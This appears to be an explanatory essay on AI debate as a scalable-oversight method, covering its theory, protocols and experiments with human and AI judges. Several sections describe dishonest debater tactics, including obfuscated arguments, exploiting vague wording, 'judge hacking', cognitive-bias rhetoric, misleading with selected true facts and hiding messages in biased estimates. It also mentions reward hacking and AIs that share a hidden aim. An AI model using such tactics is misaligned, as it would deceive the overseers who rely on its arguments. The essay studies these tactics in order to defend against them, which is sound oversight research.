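| Defender, critic | There is an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Defender, critic, defender, and so on | There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z such that, and so on, the judge accepts | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an extremely long time. For example, a computer can count the primes up to 2^100 by checking one number after another and remembering only the running total, but it has to check about 10^30 numbers. In the debate about prime numbers described earlier, the critic kept choosing the half of the range that contained the defender's error. For the primes up to 2^100, the critic would make about 100 such choices, and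 then the judge would check a single number. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle every question in PSPACE if both AIs play optimally. Optimal play means that each AI always finds the best possible statement, however much computation that takes. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle, as long as the debaters are strong enough. But a real critic may fail to find a shorter route that exists, and the defender will then win with the second-best route. Irving and colleagues called their results "analogies only" and did not expect trained AIs to answer everything in PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most of this theory also assumes the judge is known and ignores how the debaters would learn.

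### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters might not need unlimited computing power if they knew good shortcuts. An AI that understands a subject well could guide the judge through a small part of a huge argument without having to work through the rest itself. Barnes and Christiano tested this idea with people as debaters and judges, mainly on physics problems (*Debate update*, 2020).

Researchers found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. Their remedy for AIs was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it used the word. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE. But the researchers had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which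 both debaters know to be flawed although neither can find the flaw.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Suppose a dishonest defender claims that the number is prime. The defender splits the possible values of the smallest factor into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor.

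The critic can infer that one of these sub-claims is false but can't identify which one. If it could always identify the false one, it could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times. It can't find the factor, so it has to guess. If it guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range that doesn't contain a factor, and the defender wins.

The critic could instead offer a proof that the quick test is reliable. But the defender can reply that this proof must contain a mistake somewhere, which is what the critic said about the defender's argument. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this reply would work in practice. An honest debater could explain that mistakes in the proof would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048, so failing to find any is stronger evidence that none exist.

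They were more worried about arguments where the judge can't see such a difference, and gave a general method for making them. Suppose a defender has to support a false claim, F. It picks a statement, A, that seems equally likely to be true or false, and makes two sub-claims: "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". If A is true, the second sub-claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The defender can split each sub-claim in a similar way. After ten rounds, it has 1,024 small claims of which only one is false, and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

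Barnes and Christiano could apparently construct arguments like this for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a train on a circular track. Honest arguments could look much the same. One honest argument had around 30 claims when it was less than half finished. On its most disputed final claim, one side was almost 100% sure and the other 96% sure, so the judge would have needed to be extremely well calibrated to choose between them.

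One conclusion about debate is that a judge can trust a large argument only if random checks of its parts would probably expose a flaw. This could be because the argument isn't too large, or because its conclusion would still hold unless the argument contained many mistakes. If the debaters have limited computing power, the class of questions debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also make random choices.

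Leike answered this objection in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. He thought people could judge the primality example, because an AI could explain how the quick test works and they could accept its result as evidence. He thought it would be harder to judge cases where an AI has a reliable intuition that it can't justify. Another AI could point out the lack of evidence, and people would discard the work even though it might be right. Leike thought automated alignment research could probably succeed despite losing such work.

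That rule is sensible when evidence is visibly missing, but an obfuscated argument comes with plenty of evidence, because nearly every step is true. To be safe, people would have to discard every long argument that a single hidden mistake could overturn, including the honest ones. Two of the later protocols do something close to this.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided obfuscated arguments by making the defender write out its whole argument. In the simplest version, each step is small enough for a person to check. The critic points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone.

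In the "doubly efficient" debate protocol, an honest critic can always win against a false argument, because it can go through the steps one by one and predict what a person would say about each. This takes only slightly more computation than solving the problem honestly, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same whether the argument has a hundred steps or a million. The protocol is called doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

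A more elaborate version allows for disagreement. Suppose an AI reviews the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must exclude any study with a clear flaw in its method. It excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would agree it is flawed. If the critic objects, the company asks a sample of people. The defender wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%, and otherwise the critic wins.

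Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long argument, so the number of human judgements needed grows with the square of how much such errors can change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the computer program Lean to check a proof of a slightly modified version of this theorem.

A drawback of the protocol is that the written argument can be very long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the same research, considers an AI that has learned a quick shortcut from its training data. Justifying the shortcut in steps that people can check might take an argument as long as the training data. People have a milder form of this problem. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many answers that they couldn't defend, in a reasonable time, with an argument a layperson could check step by step.

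Letting the debate narrow again would make the argument shorter. Suppose the AI's own reasoning has 1,000 steps and explaining each one to a person would take another 1,000, so the full argument has a million steps. If the critic first chooses one of the AI's steps and the defender explains only that one, the debate needs only about 2,000 steps. But the defender can then include steps that neither AI knows to be true or false, and the critic may be unable to tell which one to choose.

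The post suggests that the critic could test whether the defender can solve problems like the ones in its argument. In the primality example, the critic could multiply two large primes and challenge the defender to say which range contains the smaller one. The critic would know the answer, and a defender that kept getting such questions wrong could not credibly claim to know which ranges contain no factors of RSA-2048. This approach works for some kinds of problem but not others.

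### Letting the critic be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still narrows the debate to one sub-claim at a time, but no longer requires the critic to find the false one. Instead, the critic estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The defender then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that sub-claim, and a human judges the last one. The defender earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the critic's errors, with more points for larger errors.

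Suppose the defender makes ten sub-claims and one is false, but neither AI knows which. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. The defender will probably pick a true one, and the critic's estimate for it will be off by only ten percentage points. If the defender hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, the critic's error there will be about one point. The defender therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

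An honest defender might also receive too little reward. If all ten sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, a critic can cast serious doubt on the conclusion by slightly doubting each sub-claim. The defender can then show only that the critic is slightly wrong about each one. To be sure of winning, the defender needs a "stable" argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the sub-claims only slightly affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to a programmer who supplies so many tests that a reviewer can trust the code without being certain about any one test.

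The defender may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims, and the protocol will reject those. This is the safer kind of mistake, since an honest critic can still beat false claims when the defender's argument is unstable. But a company that needs an answer might get a rejection even when both AIs know the claim is true.

The guarantee has other weaknesses. It applies on average over many questions, so a particular wrong answer might still get through. The critic's best strategy depends on the defender's, and the proof shows only that a good strategy exists. Its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so nobody could run it. The proof's limit on the critic's work also grows about eightfold with each additional sub-claim in a step, so ten sub-claims multiply it by about a billion.

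Mathematical guarantees can also be wrong. The main theorem in the original version of the paper contained a mistake because it relied on a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake, joined the paper as authors, and then designed a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen.

### Measuring how much a mistake matters

In the protocol that Li and colleagues designed, the critic doesn't have to estimate whether any sub-claim is true. It only has to understand how the sub-claims support the conclusion. A debate goes like this:

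1. The defender answers the question.
2. The defender splits its answer into sub-claims and states which of them are true. A simple rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as "most of them must be true", determines whether they support the answer.
3. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the sub-claims. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, the defender loses immediately.
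4. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more. The defender has to split that sub-claim in turn.
5. After a fixed number of levels, a person rules on the last sub-claim. The defender wins if the person agrees with what it said.

The earlier example of the social science paper shows why random picking can work. Suppose there are 99 papers, the assumption passes if at least 50 of them are correct and support it, and the defender says that 66 do. If the assumption fails, at most 49 papers qualify, so the defender is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17/66 chance, or just over 1/4, of picking a false sub-claim.

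The conclusion is much more fragile if the defender claims only 50 papers. The defender could then be lying about just one, and the critic's chance of picking it is 1/50.

The sensitivity, ρ (rho), measures this fragility. The critic gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of mistakes that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If the critic picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is wrong.

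The weights matter when some sub-claims are more important than others. Suppose the conclusion also requires a particular dataset to be genuine. A mistake about the dataset would overturn the conclusion on its own, so that sub-claim gets a weight of 1, and ρ rises to about 4.9. The critic should investigate the dataset about 20% of the time and a random paper the other 80%. The critic then has at least a 20% chance of picking a false sub-claim, wherever the defender has lied.

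If the claim being debated is false, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of moving to another false claim. Over *d* levels, its chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1/ρ^*d*. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, so the AIs have to repeat the debate many times. After about 190 debates, the critic has a 95% chance of having caught a lying defender at least once. An honest defender with a suitable argument wins every time if the judge makes no mistakes, so a single loss is enough to reject the claim.

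These repetitions take little work compared with checking the whole argument. If the defender splits each claim into *q* sub-claims, a complete argument with *d* levels ends in *q*^*d* final claims. With 99 sub-claims per claim and three levels, there are 970,299 final claims.

| What the defender says at each step | Sensitivity ρ | ρ³ for three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 sub-claims are true, and the conclusion needs 50 | about 4 | 64 |
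| 50 of 99 sub-claims are true, and the conclusion needs 50 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 sub-claims are true, and the conclusion needs all 99 | 99 | 970,299 |

When every sub-claim has to be true, random picking is no better than checking the whole argument. Checking everything is manageable if there are only a few sub-claims. The proposal to train models to confess had five and needed all of them, so its sensitivity is 5, and three levels of similar arguments would have only 125 final claims. Long mathematical proofs are much harder to check, because one bad step among thousands can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that in future protocols the AIs could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and debate only those that depend on messier evidence.

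The new protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but offers stronger guarantees. They hold for each individual question instead of on average. Honesty is the best strategy for both AIs whatever the opponent does, so the critic doesn't need a strategy designed for a particular defender. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They still assume that an honest defender can find an argument with low sensitivity and knows the right answer to every sub-claim in it.

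### A limit on what better rules can do

Li and colleagues also proved that better debate rules can't greatly reduce the work of checking if people's judgement is a "black box", meaning that the AIs and the judge can learn what a person would say about a question only by asking or by predicting the answer, one question at a time. All earlier theoretical work on debate makes the same assumption.

The proof assumes that an honest critic works with the judge, and that they can see the defender's complete argument and choose each question in light of earlier answers. Even with these advantages, they need at least 0.9 × ρ^*d* answers to be right at least 95% of the time. For an argument with three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at every step, that is 58 answers. With fewer, however they choose their questions, they will rarely examine some set of final claims that could overturn the conclusion,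 and a dishonest defender can put its mistakes in those claims.

Doubly-efficient debate does not break this limit, because the limit counts the critic's predictions of what people would say as well as actual human judgements. The protocol needs only a few human judgements because it shifts the work to the critic, which may have to make a prediction for every step of the written argument.

The limit applies to a particular way of splitting up a claim, so a defender can lower it by finding a less fragile argument. It also assumes that the final questions are different. If 99 sub-claims reduced to the same question, a single answer would settle them all.

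Much more might be possible if we could look inside the black box. A well-known theorem in computer science shows that an untrusted AI with no opponent could convince a quick judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE. But the method uses the exact code of the computation being checked, and it fails in general when that computation depends on a black box. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement in this way.

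*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) found two situations where a single AI is enough even though the computation relies on outside judgements. In one, the conclusion would stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgements were wrong. Li and colleagues point out that this is a special case of low sensitivity. The single AI also has to follow a computation that is fully fixed at the start, whereas a debater can work out its argument as it goes. In the other, the judgements must follow a simple algebraic pattern, and there is no obvious reason why people's opinions about research would.

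Li and colleagues also ask whether a protocol could make more use of the critic's abilities. Their critic picks sub-claims at random even when it could work out which are false. The critic can solve the same problems as the defender, so it might be able to exploit the limits on what the defender can compute, but nobody has yet found rules that let it do so.

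## Do the proofs apply to open-ended research claims?

The theorems about debate hold only if the question has a right answer, the judge rules correctly on small enough sub-claims, and everyone accepts how those sub-claims combine. The newer protocols also require that the conclusion not depend too heavily on any one sub-claim, and that an honest debater be able to find a winning argument.

Counting the primes up to 1,000 meets these conditions. The proposal to spend a quarter's alignment compute on training models to admit cheating is a better test of whether the conditions hold in research. It depends on five sub-claims: the training makes models admit cheating more often, the effect holds on new tasks, the measure tracks honesty, the effect survives in a model that nobody has built yet, and the compute has no better use.

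### Does the question have a right answer?

The claim "The money has no better use" may be neither true nor false, because it depends partly on a value judgement. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions an AI about its argument, and explicitly excludes statements that are neither true nor false.

People can sometimes reword the question so that it has an answer. The director could ask whether the training would at least halve unadmitted cheating on a particular set of tests when the company applies it to its next model, although nobody will know the answer until that model exists. But the new question leaves out whatever the tests miss, and someone has to judge whether it is close enough to the original.

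A dishonest debater can also exploit vague wording. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 12 debates where an AI judge chose the wrong side on a general-knowledge question. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited its answer. The sample is small, but these were short questions with known answers, and a research question like "Does the measure track honesty?" can be interpreted in many more ways.

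Some proofs avoid the problem by changing what counts as correct. In doubly-efficient debate, the right answer is whatever people would conclude if they judged every step. The question "Would most people call this confession honest?" then has an answer, even if philosophers can't agree on what honesty is. The theorem guarantees that debate will reproduce people's judgement with much less work, but not that their judgement is good.

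### What if the judge is wrong?

A company can average out random mistakes by asking enough people, but not the mistakes those people share. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* says the design of the debate has to make up for shared mistakes, for example through the choice of when to consult people and how to train them.

Even random mistakes by the judge can increase the number of debates needed. The protocol that Li and colleagues designed rejects a claim if the defender loses even one of about 190 debates. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final sub-claims, an honest defender will lose at least one debate about 85% of the time. The company would therefore have to tolerate some losses, and it might then need several hundred debates to distinguish an honest defender, who loses 1% of them, from a liar who loses about 2.5%.

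Zhang and colleagues found the same tension when a person checks the work of a single AI. In their example, a conference organiser checks a schedule against randomly chosen requirements, such as no speaker having two talks at once. If the schedule breaks five of 100 requirements and the organiser makes no mistakes, 35 random checks will expose the problem about 83% of the time. But if the organiser gets each check right only 98% of the time, a schedule that meets every requirement has a 49% chance of passing all 35.

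The proofs establish how reliable such a review will be if someone supplies upper limits on both kinds of error. For the schedule, counting the requirements gives part of these limits, but nobody knows how often a reviewer would accept a false claim that a measure tracks honesty. Buhl and colleagues' safety case has a similar gap, because they don't know how much systematic error is too much. Error can also enter both when people judge and when an AI learns to imitate them.

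Debaters might learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors, which Voudouris, Witte and Akata call "judge hacking". According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, their 2026 paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argues that these errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They think a judge's performance on the worst sub-claims a debater could reach matters more than average performance. The defender decides how to split up its argument, so even if a judge is right about 95% of sub-claims, the defender can aim for the other 5%.

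If judges tend to accept technical-sounding admissions, such as the phrase "compatibility value", a defender could split its claim about honesty so that every false sub-claim concerns such an admission. The critic could then find a lie and still lose. Something similar happened on a set of logic problems in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. The judge's own logical errors caused 11 of the 12 wrong verdicts examined, although the losing side had often pointed out the real flaw. Current models would probably do better on those problems, but they could fail in the same way on arguments that are hard for them.

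People are also susceptible to rhetoric. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about detective stories with known culprits. They then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies or length, or to exploit people's attachment to the first thing they hear. The rewritten side was right in only some of the debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate, and the rewriting moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

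Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect than the study found. However, training would also select for effective rhetoric. The effects might partly cancel out if both debaters learned the same tricks, but only one side used them in this study.

### How mistakes add up in training

Lechner and colleagues assume that the debaters have to learn from the judge's verdicts what the judge will accept, and they count the wrong answers the debaters give while learning. Let *d* be the smallest limit on wrong answers that the debaters can guarantee with a perfect judge. If *k* verdicts are wrong, then on some problems every learning method leads to a number of wrong answers proportional to *d* × *k*. For example, if *d* is 20 and the judge gives ten wrong verdicts in 1,000 debates (1%), the debaters could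 give something like 200 wrong answers (20%), ignoring a constant factor.

Learning from labelled examples is much less sensitive to errors than learning from a judge's verdicts. The learner normally sees the correct answer after each attempt, and its error rate eventually approaches the share of labels that are wrong. Debaters see only the verdict, never the correct answer. If they rule out every theory of the judge's standards that conflicts with a verdict, a single wrong verdict can make them rule out the correct theory.

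Lechner and colleagues limit the damage with a method based on majority votes, which leads to at most 16 × *d* × *k* wrong answers on average. They also constructed the bad cases to be difficult, so real training may be more robust. Still, a company that finds its judges are right 99% of the time can't assume that the AI they train will be right about as often.

### Ten papers with the same assumption

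Everyone has to agree at the start on a rule for combining the answers to the sub-claims, and that rule has to give the right answer whenever those answers are right.

The proposal about admitting cheating needs all five sub-claims to be true. That rule is clear if each sub-claim is simply true or false, but less clear if each has a probability. Suppose each is 90% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 59%, but it could be as high as 90% if they always fail together, or as low as 50% if no two ever fail together.

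*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that debate has a serious problem with overall safety assessments. Debate combines sub-claims by deduction, but the evidence about a new model's safety consists of uncertain results that depend on one another in complicated ways. No existing protocol has a good method for combining such results.

Suppose ten papers each test whether a company's next model confesses honestly. Each has an 80% chance of a favourable result if the model is safe, and a 40% chance if it isn't. One favourable paper therefore doubles the odds that the model is safe, and ten independent ones multiply them by 2^10 = 1,024. If the odds were even at first, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%.

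Now suppose that all ten papers assume the AI grading the confessions can recognise cheating. There is a 10% chance that the new model cheats too subtly for this grader. If so, each paper has an 80% chance of a favourable result whether or not the model is safe. The chance of ten favourable papers about an unsafe model is then

0.9 × 0.4^10 + 0.1 × 0.8^10 ≈ 0.0108

For a safe model, the chance is 0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, which is only about ten times as high. The odds that the model is safe are now about 10 to 1, so there is a 9% chance that it is unsafe.

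| Favourable papers | Chance that the shared assumption fails | Odds that the model is safe, starting from even |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 1,024 to 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.9 to 1 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 to 1 |
| 10 | 5% | 19.6 to 1 |

Ninety more papers of the same kind would add almost nothing. Investigating the grader would help the company much more, because halving the doubt about it would nearly double the odds.

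Separate debates about the ten papers wouldn't reveal the problem, because each paper may be right about what it found. A critic could attack the way the defender combined them, if the rules allowed this and the critic noticed the shared assumption. Some are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique. Others may come from the AIs' common training or from biases that all the human reviewers share. Three or more papers can be connected as a group even when no two of them are. New abilities can also connect papers. If the next model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out could fail at once.

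The defender could claim that the papers share no doubtful assumptions, but showing this is as hard as showing that a program has no security holes. Using only a few important papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust an AI to choose them. The Security Institute's researchers think methods from safety engineering might help, such as diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A diagram would at least give the critic something specific to challenge.

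### Can the conclusion survive a mistake?

The proposal about admitting cheating has a sensitivity of 5. If the rules allowed at most 4, the defender would lose before anyone looked at the evidence.

The defender could try to strengthen the weakest part. It might offer ten lines of evidence that the effect will persist in a future model, such as trends across models of different sizes, and claim that nine are sound and six would be enough. At least four of the nine would have to be wrong to overturn this argument, so its sensitivity is only 9/4, or 2.25.

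But all ten lines of evidence come from existing models, so somebody still has to decide whether six sound results about those models justify a conclusion about a new one. That is the fuzziest judgement in the argument, and the defender has moved it from the sub-claims into the combining rule. Sensitivity measures only how much the conclusion depends on mistakes in the sub-claims, so the argument would look robust even if the rule were wrong.

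The restriction works better for the claim that the training raises admissions. Several teams could test this on different models and tasks, and the conclusion would still hold if one or two of the experiments were flawed.

### Can the debaters find the winning argument?

Many of the theorems show that an honest debater has a winning strategy. Lechner and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the debater can find it. They also question the usual assumption that AIs will surpass people mainly in computing power. They think AIs are more likely to surpass people by having learned things about the world that people haven't.

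Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debate may not reach truths that an AI knows only through rules of thumb. A critic that has seen thousands of training runs might correctly expect a training method to stop working on larger models, but still lose the debate to a defender who presents a clear graph. Prover-estimator debate, which the safety case uses, has this problem. Some other protocols, such as cross-examination, avoid it, and Buhl and colleagues hope that later protocols will combine the advantages of both kinds.

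Having the AIs compete can also make it harder for them to learn. Lechner and colleagues constructed a problem on which opposing debaters can get half the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters get at most one wrong. On all but one question, the defender has to guess which of two arguments will persuade the judge, so in the worst case it loses half its debates even when its answers are right. The remaining question is easy, because the defender can learn the answer from a single verdict. But a defender that aims only to lose at most half its debates in the worst case can get this question wrong half the time and still meet its target.

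This example is artificial, since a sensible defender would just learn the easy answer. Some experimental evidence also supports cooperation. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked together to reduce their disagreements to simpler claims that a weak judge could check. This improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, and as much as 27.5% in some conditions.

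However, the theory behind cooperation assumes that both AIs want to lead the judge to the truth. A company that thinks its AIs might share a hidden aim has a good reason to make them compete, even if they learn more slowly.

### Misleading people with true statements

A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave people with a false impression. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and one AI proves it. But that AI also aims to make people blame poor maintenance, so it chooses evidence that suggests poor maintenance was the cause. The judge never considers whether it was.

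The same could happen in the debate about admitting cheating. Suppose the training is worth funding. The defender could support it with examples in which models reported their own misbehaviour before anyone else noticed. All of the examples might be true, but the research director could conclude from them that the company can safely cut back on monitoring. This matters most when people read the transcript as advice. When debate is used to train models, the company may use only the verdict.

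Holland and colleagues prove a narrower result about doubly-efficient debate, in which the defender estimates the probability of each step. Because the rules have to tolerate small errors in these estimates, a defender can make all of them slightly too high to send one message or slightly too low to send another, and still win about as often. The amount of information it can send grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the bias.

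This would be a very slow way to send a message. The theorem's guarantee that a bias won't affect the defender's chances holds only for biases below about 0.04 percentage points. A bias that small would take on the order of a million steps to convey a single yes or no. Debaters who argue in ordinary language have far more freedom, because they can choose which facts to mention and in what order. The bridge is therefore a more convincing reason than the theorem to worry about them.

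Holland and colleagues suggest letting the critic object when a series of estimates all lean the same way. Examining 100 steps together can expose a bias about ten times smaller than examining a single step can, although it gives the judge more work. It is less obvious how a critic could measure bias in a debater's choice of true examples.

### Using the theorems to design better debates

A good objection can help a judge even if no theorem guarantees the right verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, AIs trained directly on a fallible AI judge's approval learned to exploit the judge, and debate reduced this. The experiment used mathematics problems with known answers, so it doesn't show whether debate also helps with open-ended questions.

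The theorems also help a company find bad scoring rules before it trains anything. Suppose a company scores the critic by how many debates it loses in the worst case. The critic can't beat a sound argument, so in the worst case it loses every debate, and a lazy critic scores the same as a diligent one. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which this rule leads to wrong answers in at least a quarter of debates on average. If the score counts only the losses the critic could have avoided, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, no matter how many debates there are. A company would still need to tell which losses were avoidable, which is harder for research proposals than for a small mathematical example.

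Splitting up a claim can help even when the sub-claims remain fuzzy, as long as each is easier to judge than the original claim. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* accepts this, but considers how often it is true in alignment research an open question. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

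For the proposal to train models to admit cheating, "Does this confession mention the rule that the model broke?" is much easier to judge than "Will this training make future models honest?" But "How much can we learn about the next model from experiments on current ones?" may be no easier to judge than the question about honesty.

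## Do debates help judges reach correct answers in experiments?

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often the judge is right. These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In many versions, researchers assign the AI the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right 50% of the time.

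In the early experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) hired members of New York University's debate team to argue about short stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the stories, and judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) got the same result with AI debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) then added questions with no hidden text. Debate slightly outperformed consultancy, but according to *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, whose own experiments got similar results, debate beat judging alone for only one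 of Kenton's four AI judges.

People judging an alignment proposal can usually read all of it, so experiments without a hidden text are more relevant.

### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One pair was about the American government's policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that it banned them, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Each person chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

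The study collected 507 human judgements in five versions of the experiment. The main results were:

| What people had to go on | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

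The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 68%. The final score was also nine points higher with debate than with consultancy, but in groups this small, that gap could easily be chance.

The changes of mind are more convincing evidence. Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, 41% of those who were wrong switched to the right answer, but 44% of those who were right switched to the wrong one. So a single adviser could lead people away from the truth about as well as towards it, while debate mostly led them towards it. This gives some support to the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

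Consultancy raised people's confidence by 16 points on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate, while debate raised it by 10 points. Zhang and colleagues report that in the 2023 experiment with short stories, many mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to bring that evidence up.

People who began with a false belief about the whole topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed, improved from 20% to 44% accuracy. That is a large gain, but they were still wrong more often than right.

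Voting produced the best results. Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate, and the voters did not see one another's votes. In another version, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after the debate. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, but their confidence rose.

If people's mistakes were independent, a majority vote could turn a small advantage over chance into high accuracy. A majority of 101 people who are each right 57.6% of the time would be right about 94% of the time. But people who read the same debate may fall for the same bad argument.

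Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) had already tested debate on COVID-19 and climate change, more contested subjects on which people often have strong opinions. They used only claims that reliable sources could settle, though. According to Carro and colleagues, debate outperformed consultancy in that study, but the human judges improved less than those in Carro and colleagues' own study.

### AI judges gained less

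When Carro and colleagues replaced the human judges with AI models, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Accuracy for Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The larger models probably knew most of the answers already, so debate could add little. The researchers therefore told some judges to hold a false belief about the topic, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Under these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret, because a model that kept the false belief may only have been following its instructions.

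The experiments with AI juries are more informative. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels of different models, they gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. Still, these results give little reason to expect several copies of one model to correct one another.

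### When does a critic help?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when an AI judge benefits from a critic, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One AI proposed an answer, and a critic said whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker AI then judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its own answer with no critic.

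The researchers scored the judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The judge also checked what the critic said, for example by working through an input that was supposed to break the program. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

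Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same. For filtering research, approving fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer correct ones, as Leike had argued.

The critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on several rounds to narrow a disagreement. However, these judges could see the whole problem and answer, so they had less need for narrowing than they would with a large body of research.

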